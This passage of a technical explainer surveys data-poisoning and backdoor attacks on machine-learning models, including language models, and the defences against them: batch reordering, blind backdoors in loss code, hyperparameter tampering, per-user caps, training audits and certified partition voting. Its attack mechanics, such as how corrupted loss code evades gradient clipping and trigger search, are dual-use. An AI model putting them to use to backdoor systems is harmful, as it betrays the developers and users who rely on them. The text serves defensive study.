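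Shumailov and colleagues tried four such orders on two sets of photographs and on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. They reordered whole batches without changing their contents in one version of the attack and sorted individual examples into new batches in the other. They also tested both versions with fresh data on each pass instead of the recorded first pass. The table shows the range of test accuracy across the four orders, with 32 examples per batch.

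| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered, recorded data | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Whole batches reordered, fresh data | 89–90% | 72–75% | 90–91% |
| Examples sorted into new batches, recorded data | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |
| Examples sorted into new batches, fresh data | 11–35% | 57–62% | 50–89% |

Each figure comes from the best point in a single training run. When the attack sorted recorded photographs, that point was the first pass, before the sorting began. In almost all later passes, the models did little better than guessing.

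Sorting individual examples does more damage than reordering whole batches because it makes the batches very different from one another. Randomly filled batches are all fairly similar, so their order matters less. Reordering whole batches caused an 11-to-12-point drop on CIFAR-10, but the order probably explains little of it, since the drop nearly vanished with fresh data. The attack replayed recorded images, so the model no longer got new random crops and rotations. It reached more than 99% accuracy on its training images, compared with 95.5% without the attack, which suggests that it overfitted for lack of augmentation.

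A developer is unlikely to release a classifier that is right only a third of the time, so the most damaging version of the attack mainly wastes computing time. A brief attack is harder to recognise. In another test, the researchers manipulated the data order only in the tenth pass and kept it random in all the others. Reordering whole batches from low to high loss in that pass still left accuracy 3% lower at pass 100. The worst sequence they tried used batches that each contained a single class.

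### Backdoors from genuine images

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors with a method that goes beyond reordering, because it can repeat some genuine examples and omit others. Every image is still authentic and correctly labeled. The attack code privately makes a batch with triggers and false labels and computes its gradient. It then draws 300 random selections of genuine examples and delivers the one whose gradient is closest to the private batch's. The AugMix attack also uses gradient matching, but this method finds the match by trial and error.

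They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 for ten clean passes and then fed it such batches. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five of these batches. When the trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole image and the attacker could compute the model's own gradients, the attack success rate was 91%. It was 99.7% with openly poisoned images and about 10% without any attack. Clean accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% without the attack.

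The attack was much less reliable under other conditions. When the attacker had to use a stand-in model, the flag's success rate was between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size. It also varied widely with the target class. A trigger of nine white lines reached at most 34% with access to the model and 18% without. The researchers could mostly control the model's answers on inputs far from its training data, which may be why a pattern covering the whole picture worked best.

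### Loss code that makes its own poison

Changing the loss code gives an attacker more control. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the attacker alters only the function that computes the loss. This function receives the model, a batch and its labels, and returns a number that the rest of the software uses to update the model. The corrupted version works in four steps:

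1. It computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$ on the batch.
2. It copies the batch, adds the trigger, replaces the labels, and computes the loss $\ell_{m^*}$ on the copy.
3. It computes the gradient of each loss and uses them to choose a weight for each.
4. It returns the weighted sum in place of the ordinary loss.

The poisoned inputs exist only in memory while the function runs. The combined loss is

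$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{ev}$$

The last term is optional and trains the model to evade a particular defence. The weights are difficult to choose because the two main goals conflict. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its normal job. The right balance depends on the data and the model, which the attacker never gets to see. So the code recalculates the weights during training by solving

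$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla \ell_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,\;\; \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with length 1 for the ordinary loss and 3 for the backdoor loss. With equal weights, a small step would lower the backdoor loss nine times as much as the ordinary loss. The formula gives the ordinary loss a weight of 0.9 and the backdoor loss a weight of 0.1, so a small step lowers both by the same amount.

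The attacker has to know what the model is for, roughly what the data look like and which architectures the developer might use. A white pixel, for example, would be a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic. But the attacker doesn't need the training data, the hyperparameters or the finished model, and never has to see the code run. That is why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind. They tested it on several tasks, with these results before and after the attack:

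| Model's task | Trigger | What the trigger does | Normal accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (ImageNet), trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Makes the answer "hen" | 65.3% to 65.3% | 0% to 99% |
| Recognise objects (ImageNet), fine-tuned | One pixel | Makes the answer "hen" | 69.1% to 68.9% | 0% to 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8% to 96.0% | At most 10% to 95% |
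| Count faces in a photograph | One pixel | Identifies four chosen people | 87.3% to 86.9% | 4% to 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Makes the answer "positive" | 91.4% to 91.3% | 53% to 98% |

The face counter is the most worrying of these. A shop might install it believing it only counts visitors, but someone who can alter a pixel and see the output could use it to check whether a particular person was there. The film review backdoor needs no further action from the attacker, because ordinary reviewers already mention the director.

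Defences against poisoned data don't help much here. Someone who trains on their own trusted data has no reason to use them, and inspecting the dataset would reveal nothing. One defence limits the size of each gradient and adds noise, so that a few unusual examples can't change the model much. In the researchers' test, it stopped an attack that poisoned 1% of the dataset. It failed against the corrupted loss code, which adds poison to every batch, and the backdoor still worked 99% of the time. The researchers also evaded a method that searches a finished model for small triggers, though doing so lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 0.9 points.

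The attack leaves traces in the code and increases the time and memory that training takes. To reduce the extra work, the malicious code can run only once the model has nearly finished learning, or on only one batch in ten. Few developers know exactly how long a run should take on their hardware, so a small slowdown may not arouse suspicion.

### Changing the hyperparameters directly

Changing a hyperparameter can mean editing a single number in a settings file. In the toy model of a word that no clean example contains, $k$ poisoned examples raise the word's weight to $k/(k+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. With $\lambda$ at 10, one poisoned example raises the weight to 0.09. If an attacker lowers $\lambda$ to 0.1, the same example raises it to 0.91.

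Berghoff and colleagues report no experiment on this threat, and the two studies of hyperparameters below don't test it because their attackers control only data. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied the settings themselves. For instance, Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples when fine-tuning at a high learning rate than at a low one. Someone who could raise the learning rate might therefore make another person's poisoned data several times as effective.

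Changing hyperparameters without poisoning any data would probably be much less useful for planting a backdoor. It can make a model worse, for example through a learning rate so high that training never settles. But a backdoor requires the model to learn a specific trigger, such as a yellow sticky note, and the learning rate contains no information about it.

### Poison that misleads automatic tuning

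Developers often let a program choose the hyperparameters. It trains several models with different settings and keeps the one that does best on a validation set, which is data held back from training. If that set comes from the same source as the training data, it may contain the same poison.

For example, with ten poisoned examples of the rare word, all labelled 1, the program might choose between $\lambda = 1$, which gives the word a weight of 0.91, and $\lambda = 90$, which gives it a weight of 0.1. If the validation examples also have the attacker's label, the squared errors are 0.008 and 0.81 respectively, so the program picks the weaker regularisation, $\lambda = 1$. With trusted examples of the same word, correctly labelled 0, the errors are 0.83 and 0.01, so it picks the stronger regularisation, $\lambda = 90$.

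Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, assume that the developer has a small trusted validation set $D_{\text{val}}$. They extend the attacker's two-level problem so that the developer chooses the hyperparameters $\Lambda$ in response to the poison:

$$\min_{\Lambda}\,\max_{D_p}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p, \Lambda, \theta)$$

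The attacker chooses the poisoned examples $D_p$ to maximize the loss on the trusted data, while the developer chooses the hyperparameters $\Lambda$ to minimize it. Ordinary training is nested inside this optimization problem and depends on both choices. Earlier studies kept $\Lambda$ fixed no matter how much poison the attacker added.

They tested this on logistic regression with three pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and the attacker, who knew everything about the system, poisoned up to 35% of them. When the researchers tuned the regularisation on clean data and then kept it fixed, the attack raised the error sharply. A very high fixed value resisted the attack but made the model less accurate without poison. Tuning on the trusted set avoided both problems. The regularisation grew stronger as the poison increased, up to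 a point, and the error rose only moderately.

Studies that hold regularisation fixed may therefore exaggerate how much damage an attacker can do to a developer with trusted data. But on two of the three datasets, the error under attack was lower with a smaller trusted set, because the attacker in these tests knew the set's contents and could use them to design better poison.

These attacks were meant to make the model worse in general. Tuning on trusted data may do less against a backdoor, because if the trigger is absent from that data, the tuning results give no reason to choose stronger regularisation.

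### Choosing settings that resist backdoors

A developer can get around this by planting a harmless trigger and measuring how easily the model learns it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, use this method to estimate a pipeline's "resistance point", which is roughly the poisoning rate at which the backdoor reaches half its maximum success rate. They find it by training models with increasing amounts of poisoned data and plotting how often the backdoor works.

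Nobody can test every possible backdoor, so the test uses one that should be easier to learn than any realistic attack. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input. An attacker could often fool an unpoisoned model with a patch that large, so poisoning would be pointless. Attacks with smaller or more complicated triggers should need more poison, so the measured rate is a cautious estimate.

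The method first finds settings that give high accuracy and measures their resistance point. It then poisons the data at twice that rate and searches for settings under which the model still does its normal job well but learns the planted trigger poorly. The search covers settings such as the learning rate, batch size and amount of random noise in the labels. In the experiments, it trained 360 models for each dataset.

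| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% to 86.5% | 0.006% to 0.032% | 3 to 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% to 54.6% | 0.004% to 0.010% | 51 to 128 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.7% to 90.5% | 0.035% to 0.120% | 21 to 72 |
| CelebA (smiling faces) | 92.8% to 91.4% | 0.031% to 0.121% | 50 to 197 |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 70.2% to 68.9% | 0.402% to 1.566% | 10 to 39 |

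The new settings also made more realistic attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point for a single-pixel trigger rose from 0.19% to 0.59%, or from about 97 images to 294. For a strong clean-label attack, it rose from about 9 images to 33.

Sixteen images is still very few, and increasing resistance further lowers accuracy. Raising the CIFAR-10 resistance point about ninefold reduced accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold reduced accuracy by 42. Resistant settings work partly by keeping the model from learning rare patterns, including some genuine ones. When the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on the remaining cats.

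The table also suggests how someone might tamper with settings unnoticed. Switching the CIFAR-10 model from the resistant settings back to the usual ones would cut the number of poisoned images needed from 16 to 3. Accuracy would rise by nearly 3 points, so a reviewer would probably approve the change.

*Mithridates* assumes that the training environment is secure. Its settings wouldn't protect much against corrupted loss code, which can add a poisoned copy of every batch.

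### How someone gets this access

A chatbot user can't change the data order, loss code or hyperparameters by using the chatbot. Staff, cloud providers and intruders may be able to, and an outsider can propose a change to an open-source library that the developer uses. That change would have to pass code review, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described in their paper on loss code as the only defence open-source machine-learning frameworks had against malicious code. The three popular libraries they examined had only rudimentary tests, which checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Thousands of modified copies of these libraries exist, many of them private, and outsiders can't tell who reviews the code in these copies.

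Once a malicious change gets through, it can affect every developer who installs the update, whereas a user who wants to poison two companies' chatbots has to send messages to both.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite Alex Birsan's 2021 account of using "dependency confusion" to get his code into the systems of Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. In this attack, a company's software installs a stranger's public package because it has the same name as one of the company's private packages. Birsan showed that outside code can get into large companies' systems, but he didn't poison a model. The same researchers wrote in *Mithridates* in 2023 that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on models in commercial use. That is weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice.

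### Logs, repeated runs and proof of training steps

Berghoff and colleagues recommend keeping detailed logs of training, protecting intermediate results against changes, and checking that staff are reliable. Logs of the settings would help most against a changed hyperparameter, since someone can compare them with what the team approved. For data order, Shumailov and colleagues want developers to be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. If a team fixes the random seed (the number that determines the whole sequence) before training, anyone can later work out which batches the model should have received. The log has to record the batches that reached the model, because a log from the sampling program would miss a later attack in the disk or the loading code.

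Comparing the loss code's output with a simple, separate calculation on the same batch could expose corrupted code, but a test at the start of training would miss code that waits until the model has nearly finished learning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest checking the computational graph, the record of operations that led from the input to the loss. The attack's extra loss terms require extra runs of the model, which change the graph. An expert would approve and sign the correct graph, and the software would compare it with the actual one at every training step. This works only if the attacker can't tamper with the approved copy or the check.

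The most thorough check is to repeat the training and compare the results. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, and runs normally differ slightly because hardware and software add some randomness. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating one step at a time. The trainer hands over the model from before and after a step, together with the batch and settings that supposedly produced the change. An auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer or last few layers, then measures how far those parameters are from the trainer's. If the distance is greater than honest training normally produces, the auditor rejects the step.

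The tests used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and a trainer who claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned part of it. For three of the models, checking only the last layer revealed the attack when 10% of the batch was poisoned. For the fourth, a version of Llama 3.2, 50% had to be poisoned before that check revealed the attack, but also checking a few earlier layers made it detectable at a lower percentage. Checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it. Secret extra training steps were even easier to detect, because they moved the parameters further.

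The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the method doesn't work well with LoRA, which doesn't adjust the layers that the auditor checks. Seddik and colleagues haven't yet tested it on larger models, pretraining or reinforcement learning. It also only detects departures from the declared recipe, so if the trainer truthfully reports a maliciously sorted sequence of batches, every step will pass. Every step will also pass if the trainer and the auditor have installed the same corrupted loss library, so the auditor needs a copy of the code from a source that the attacker couldn't reach.

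## Limiting what any one contributor can change

Developers who train on data from users can limit how much any one user can change the model. Logs and audits can confirm that training ran as planned, but they don't help if the plan includes learning from an attacker's ratings. Most per-user limits depend on knowing which items came from the same person, so an attacker can try to get around them by opening more accounts.

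### Caps and falling weights

The simplest limit is a cap on how much data each user can add to the training set. Suppose 10,000 users rate five answers each and one attacker rates 5,000. Without a cap, the attacker supplies 9.1% of the ratings. If the developer keeps at most 20 ratings per user, the attacker's share falls to 0.04%, and all the ordinary users' ratings are kept.

Privacy researchers also cap the number of examples from each user. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data without exposing private information, describes this step as choosing the largest possible set of examples in which no user has more than $b$. This is harder when one example belongs to several people, as an email thread does, because keeping it counts toward each person's limit.

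Bursztein also suggests weights that fall as a user reports more examples. He gives no formula, but one simple choice is to give a user's $i$-th example the weight $r^{\,i-1}$, so that $n$ examples count for

$$\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

If each further rating from a contributor counts $r = 0.9$ times as much as the one before, five ratings count as 4.1 and 5,000 count as 10. A cap of 20 ratings would instead give the first 20 equal weight.

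For language models, the cap on each user's contributions should probably be a fixed number rather than a share of the dataset, because many attacks depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their proportion. A rule that no user may supply more than 0.1% of a million ratings would allow 1,000 from one account. Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned ratings for a significant effect. With a cap of 20 ratings per account, an attacker would need five accounts to submit that many. A company that strips user IDs from feedback has to apply the cap before removing them.

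### Judging users over many messages

Developers can also estimate which users to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), using a classifier that learns to recognise unsafe messages. They gave each simulated user about ten messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled. Half the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and the other half were helpers, who always labelled correctly.

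Most of the methods in the comparison begin with cross-validation. The developer splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. When the prediction disagrees with the label a user gave a message, the user's label may be wrong. The developer can then remove that message, or remove everything from users with too many disagreements.

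A single disagreement is weak evidence. Suppose the predictions are right 80% of the time. Removing every disputed message would catch 80% of the false labels but also discard 20% of the correct ones. Over ten messages, a helper would have two disagreements on average and a troll about seven. Removing users with five or more disagreements would catch 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the helpers.

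The table shows the error on 1,000 new messages, averaged so that safe and unsafe messages count equally. "Gaslight" trolls write only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Flip disputed labels | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Remove disputed messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
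| Blend each label with the model's own prediction | 4% | 24% | 21% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove the worst users, then disputed messages from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Score each message partly by the same user's other messages | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Ideal filter that knows the false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering by user helped most when combined with filtering by message. Removing all of a user's messages did worse than removing only disputed messages, because a fifth of the trolls' labels were correct and the training set had only 200 messages. Removing the worst users and then the disputed messages brought the error to 12%, fairly close to the ideal filter's 8%.

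No method improved on ordinary training against the gaslight trolls, and most made the error worse. Nobody had supplied correctly labelled examples of those difficult messages, so there was nothing to check the trolls' labels against. This is a serious gap, since an attacker with a specific goal would behave more like a gaslight troll than like someone who mislabels everything.

Real conversations gave weaker support. Ju and colleagues took 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta opened to the public in 2022. They identified poor messages more accurately when they scored each message partly by the same user's other messages than when they judged it alone. These users had not supplied labels, so the test only covered spotting bad messages.

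In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of BlenderBot 3. Removing users whose ratings often disagreed with the model's predictions raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. The public gave about 94,000 ratings, but a reward model trained on about 23,000 ratings from paid crowdworkers was more accurate, at 88.8%. The test probably favoured the crowdworker-trained model, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers.

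The improvement may have been small because few of the ratings were malicious. About 30% of users tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages, but much of their feedback seemed genuine. Crowdworkers agreed with 81% of the thumbs-up ratings in such conversations and with 92% of those in ordinary ones. A developer who discarded every rude user's ratings would lose a lot of useful data.

### How many fake accounts it takes

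If an attack needs $P$ poisoned examples and each account may supply at most $b$, the attacker needs $P/b$ accounts, rounded up. An attack that needs 250 examples would take 13 accounts under a cap of 20. Training settings that make backdoors harder to learn, such as those *Mithridates* searches for, raise $P$ and so the number of accounts needed.

Trust scores work only while correct labels outnumber false ones, so an attacker who always lies can defeat them with slightly more accounts than there are honest users. Only users who rate the attacker's topic count, so this can take few accounts even on a chatbot with millions of users. If 30 honest people rate answers about a small company, 31 fake accounts outnumber them, and the cross-validation check may start to flag the honest users as trolls.

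Bursztein describes widespread rate limiting as a major reason for the growth of black-market forums that trade in accounts and IP addresses. Attackers can also take over real accounts, as the bots that voted "not spam" did. These accounts have a genuine history, so a rule that ignores new accounts doesn't exclude them.

A developer can make it harder to attack through multiple accounts by counting only ratings from paying customers or from accounts with a verified phone number, and by limiting each IP address as well as each account. If every account needs a $20 subscription, the 13 accounts cost $260, which wouldn't deter a serious attacker. With a cap of one rating per account, the attacker needs 250 accounts, which cost $5,000. But such a low cap also discards most of what honest users contribute, and ratings from paying customers may not reflect what other users want.

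### Tests before release

Some poisoned data will get past these checks, so the developer still has to compare each new classifier with the old one before release. The developer can run both on the same traffic. Bursztein's suggested alternatives are to try the new one on a small share of users or to run it on past data.

Averages can hide a targeted attack in such a comparison. Suppose a mail provider runs the old and new filters on a million messages, of which 1,000 come from one company. If the new filter blocks all of that company's mail, the total share of blocked mail rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Comparing results for each sender would show that the blocked share of the company's mail rose from almost nothing to 100%. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to compare answers topic by topic.

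Comparing each new model only with the previous version can also miss a slow attack. If poisoning makes the filter block another 2% of the company's mail every week, no single update looks alarming, but after 25 weeks the filter blocks half. Comparing with a much older model or using a fixed test set would reveal the total change.

A developer can require a new model to pass a trusted test set, but has to choose the set's contents deliberately. If a topic makes up one in 10,000 messages, a random test set of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing nothing about it. Even if the set contains one such message, the model could get it wrong and still pass if the pass mark is based on average accuracy. The developer should therefore require the model to get all of the most important items right.

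The correct answers must also come from a source other than the users' ratings, or the test can fail as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did. Rejection on negative impact, which tests each email before training, gives more protection but takes far more computing.

### A guarantee from voting

None of these defences says how much poison a model can withstand. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described a method that does, for classifiers:

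1. Divide the training data into $k$ parts, using a hash of each example so that other examples can't affect which part it goes to.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let all $k$ models classify a new input, and give the answer with the most votes.

Adding one poisoned example changes one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the margin between them shrinks by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer therefore can't change as long as the number of examples added or removed is at most

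$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

with one subtracted from the margin first if a tie would go to the runner-up.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 models classify an email as legitimate and 30 classify it as spam. Ten poisoned emails could at worst change the vote to 60 against 40, and 20 could bring it to a tie. Nineteen poisoned emails cannot change the result, whatever they contain. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the original is removed from one part and the altered version may be added to another.

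This proof assumes that one poisoned example completely corrupts a model, which rarely happens, so the method may withstand more poison than the proof guarantees. But the guarantee is only that the poison won't change the answer. If 70 of the clean models are wrong about the email, the guarantee applies to a wrong answer.

### Making the guarantee count users

A guarantee against 19 poisoned emails offers little protection when one account can send hundreds. The developer can fix this by hashing the user's ID instead of the example, so that all of a user's data go into the same part. One account can then corrupt only one vote, however much it submits. The email in the example would be safe from 19 malicious accounts.

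In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed this approach for federated learning, in which users' devices do part of the training and the developer never sees the data. They spread the MNIST digits evenly among 1,000 simulated users and divided the users into 500 groups. With 100 malicious users, they could guarantee correct answers on 81% of the test images, no matter what those users did.

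The proof holds only if users can't change their IDs after registering. It also takes the number of malicious accounts as given, although Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer can simulate many fake phones. A developer could group accounts by payment card or phone number and give each group one vote.

User-level differential privacy can give a similar guarantee with a single training procedure. The developer limits how much each user can affect training and adds random noise, so that the outcome is almost equally likely with or without any one user. A number $\varepsilon$ measures how much the outcome may differ. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) turns this into a number of malicious users. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the average confidence in the top two answers over the random noise in training. Leaving out a small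 correction for rare failures, $m$ malicious users can't change the top answer if

$$m < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.1, the answer is safe from ten users if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but from only one if $\varepsilon$ is 1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tested user-level privacy on text generation, but it aimed to protect users' data.

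### The cost in accuracy

With $k$ models, the guarantee covers at most about $k/2$ changes. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit because it adds votes, but it leaves each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured both effects. The last column shows how many changes the method could withstand while still guaranteeing the right answer on half the test images.

| Dataset | What the attacker can do | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
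|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

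On CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, the protection against added images was small relative to the accuracy lost. A network trained on all 50,000 images is usually more than 90% accurate. With 50 parts, accuracy fell to 70% and the defense withstood nine poisoned images. Using more parts lowered both the accuracy and the number of poisoned images it could withstand. With 1,000 parts, each model had only about 50 images to learn from.

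Attackers who can change only the labels are much easier to defend against. The models can all learn from every image and split only the labels between them, so they lose little accuracy. This defense suits systems where people rate existing content. It suits chatbots less well, because their users also write the prompts.

### Why language models are harder

Voting works badly for text because there are so many possible answers. Two models may give the same advice in different words, which splits the vote. If they vote on each token instead, every model has to run for every token, and changing one token can change everything after it.

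In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) tried the method on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics card instead of 0.3, because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

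Longer text was much harder to protect. In preference tuning with 20 models, the basic method could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed comparison, and less than one token on average against nine. It was easier to guarantee that the models wouldn't continue a particular unsafe answer. That guarantee covered 20 to 25 tokens against one changed comparison, and eight or nine tokens against nine changed comparisons.

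The measured protection was better than the proof guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker repeated an attack from *PoisonBench* with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. In the most successful case, the attack made a single model mention Tesla 48.9% of the time, but 20 voting models did so 5.7% of the time. The guarantee doesn't explain this result, since that much poison probably reached every part of the training data. Each model trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned comparisons, which may have been too few to learn the attack well.

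All these models started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantees cover only the data used for fine-tuning. To cover pretraining, developers would have to divide the web's text among hundreds of models and pretrain each one separately. Each model would learn from a small fraction of the text and would probably be much worse.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate "teacher" model on each source of data, use the teachers' agreement to write new training answers, and train a single "student" model on those answers. This avoids running many models for every user. When the teachers disagree about the next token, one rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. A stricter rule accepts a change from the original model only if every teacher moved in the same direction.

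Suppose the original model gives a brand name a probability of 1% and some other word 99%. A poisoned source raises the brand name to 90%, while a second source changes nothing. Averaging the two teachers gives the brand name 45.5%. Taking the lower probability for each word and rescaling gives it 9%, and the stricter rule leaves it at 1%.

In one test, four teacher models all learned to classify users' requests, and three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The student trained under the stricter rule, which required all four teachers to agree, gave bad advice in at most 5% of its answers and still classified about 87% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model. When agreement among three teachers was enough, 45% of the student's medical answers were bad.

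The method offers no mathematical guarantee, and Narang and colleagues did not test attackers who knew the rule and designed their data to evade it. It requires a separate teacher for each source, so it suits a developer who buys data from a few contractors better than one with millions of users. An attacker who poses as several contractors can create the agreement the rule depends on.

### How much poison any defence could withstand

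A better voting method might withstand more poison, but there may be a limit that no defence can pass. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that it depends on how many clean examples a task requires. If the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer a particular input correctly, they conjecture that no defence can withstand more than about

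$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned examples in a training set of $N$, up to a constant factor. A task that needs 500 examples would then have a limit on the order of 100 in a set of 50,000. If it needed only 50, the limit would be about 1,000.

If a learner needs at least $n$ examples to learn the task and one example in $n$ is poisoned, a random selection of $n$ contains one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't count on a clean selection.

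The simplest case for which they prove the conjecture is matching groups of inputs to labels. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with its own label and 100 examples. A learner needs about 100 random examples before it can expect to see one from a given group, so $n$ and $N/n$ are both about 100. An attacker can swap half the labels between two groups, changing 100 labels in total. Each of those two groups then has equal numbers of both labels, and no learner can tell which is correct.

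Wang and colleagues also proved the conjecture for a task that requires pure memorisation and for one with normally distributed data. If it holds in general, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. The developer can make each part just large enough to learn from, which gives about $N/n$ parts and a guarantee of the same order. Withstanding more poison would then require models that learn from fewer examples. The researchers achieved this with stronger data augmentation, which doubled the number of poisoned images that voting could withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German road signs, at about the same accuracy.

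The conjecture is compatible with the finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, even though $N/n$ grows with the dataset. The conjecture describes the best possible defence, while those models were trained in the ordinary way on all their data. More clean data could therefore protect a model in principle, if the developer had a practical method that made use of it.

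The limit applies to one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the limit may overstate the danger from attacks meant to make a model worse overall, because poisoned data that changes one answer may not change another.

### Filtering the content itself

A developer can also check each item for signs of poison, regardless of who sent it. Many filters remove outliers, which are examples that look unlike the rest of their class. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how much damage an attacker could still do by staying just inside such a filter. The estimated damage was small on two image datasets, but on a set of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data could raise the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews can differ from one another in thousands of words, which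 may leave an attacker more room to make changes that each look ordinary.

A stricter filter leaves attackers less room but removes more honest data, starting with the unusual examples, which may be the only ones that teach the model about a rare dialect or an uncommon kind of request. Filters can still easily stop crude attacks, such as emails that contain a whole dictionary. However, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al.) showed that some poisoning survives even filters built with full knowledge of the attack.
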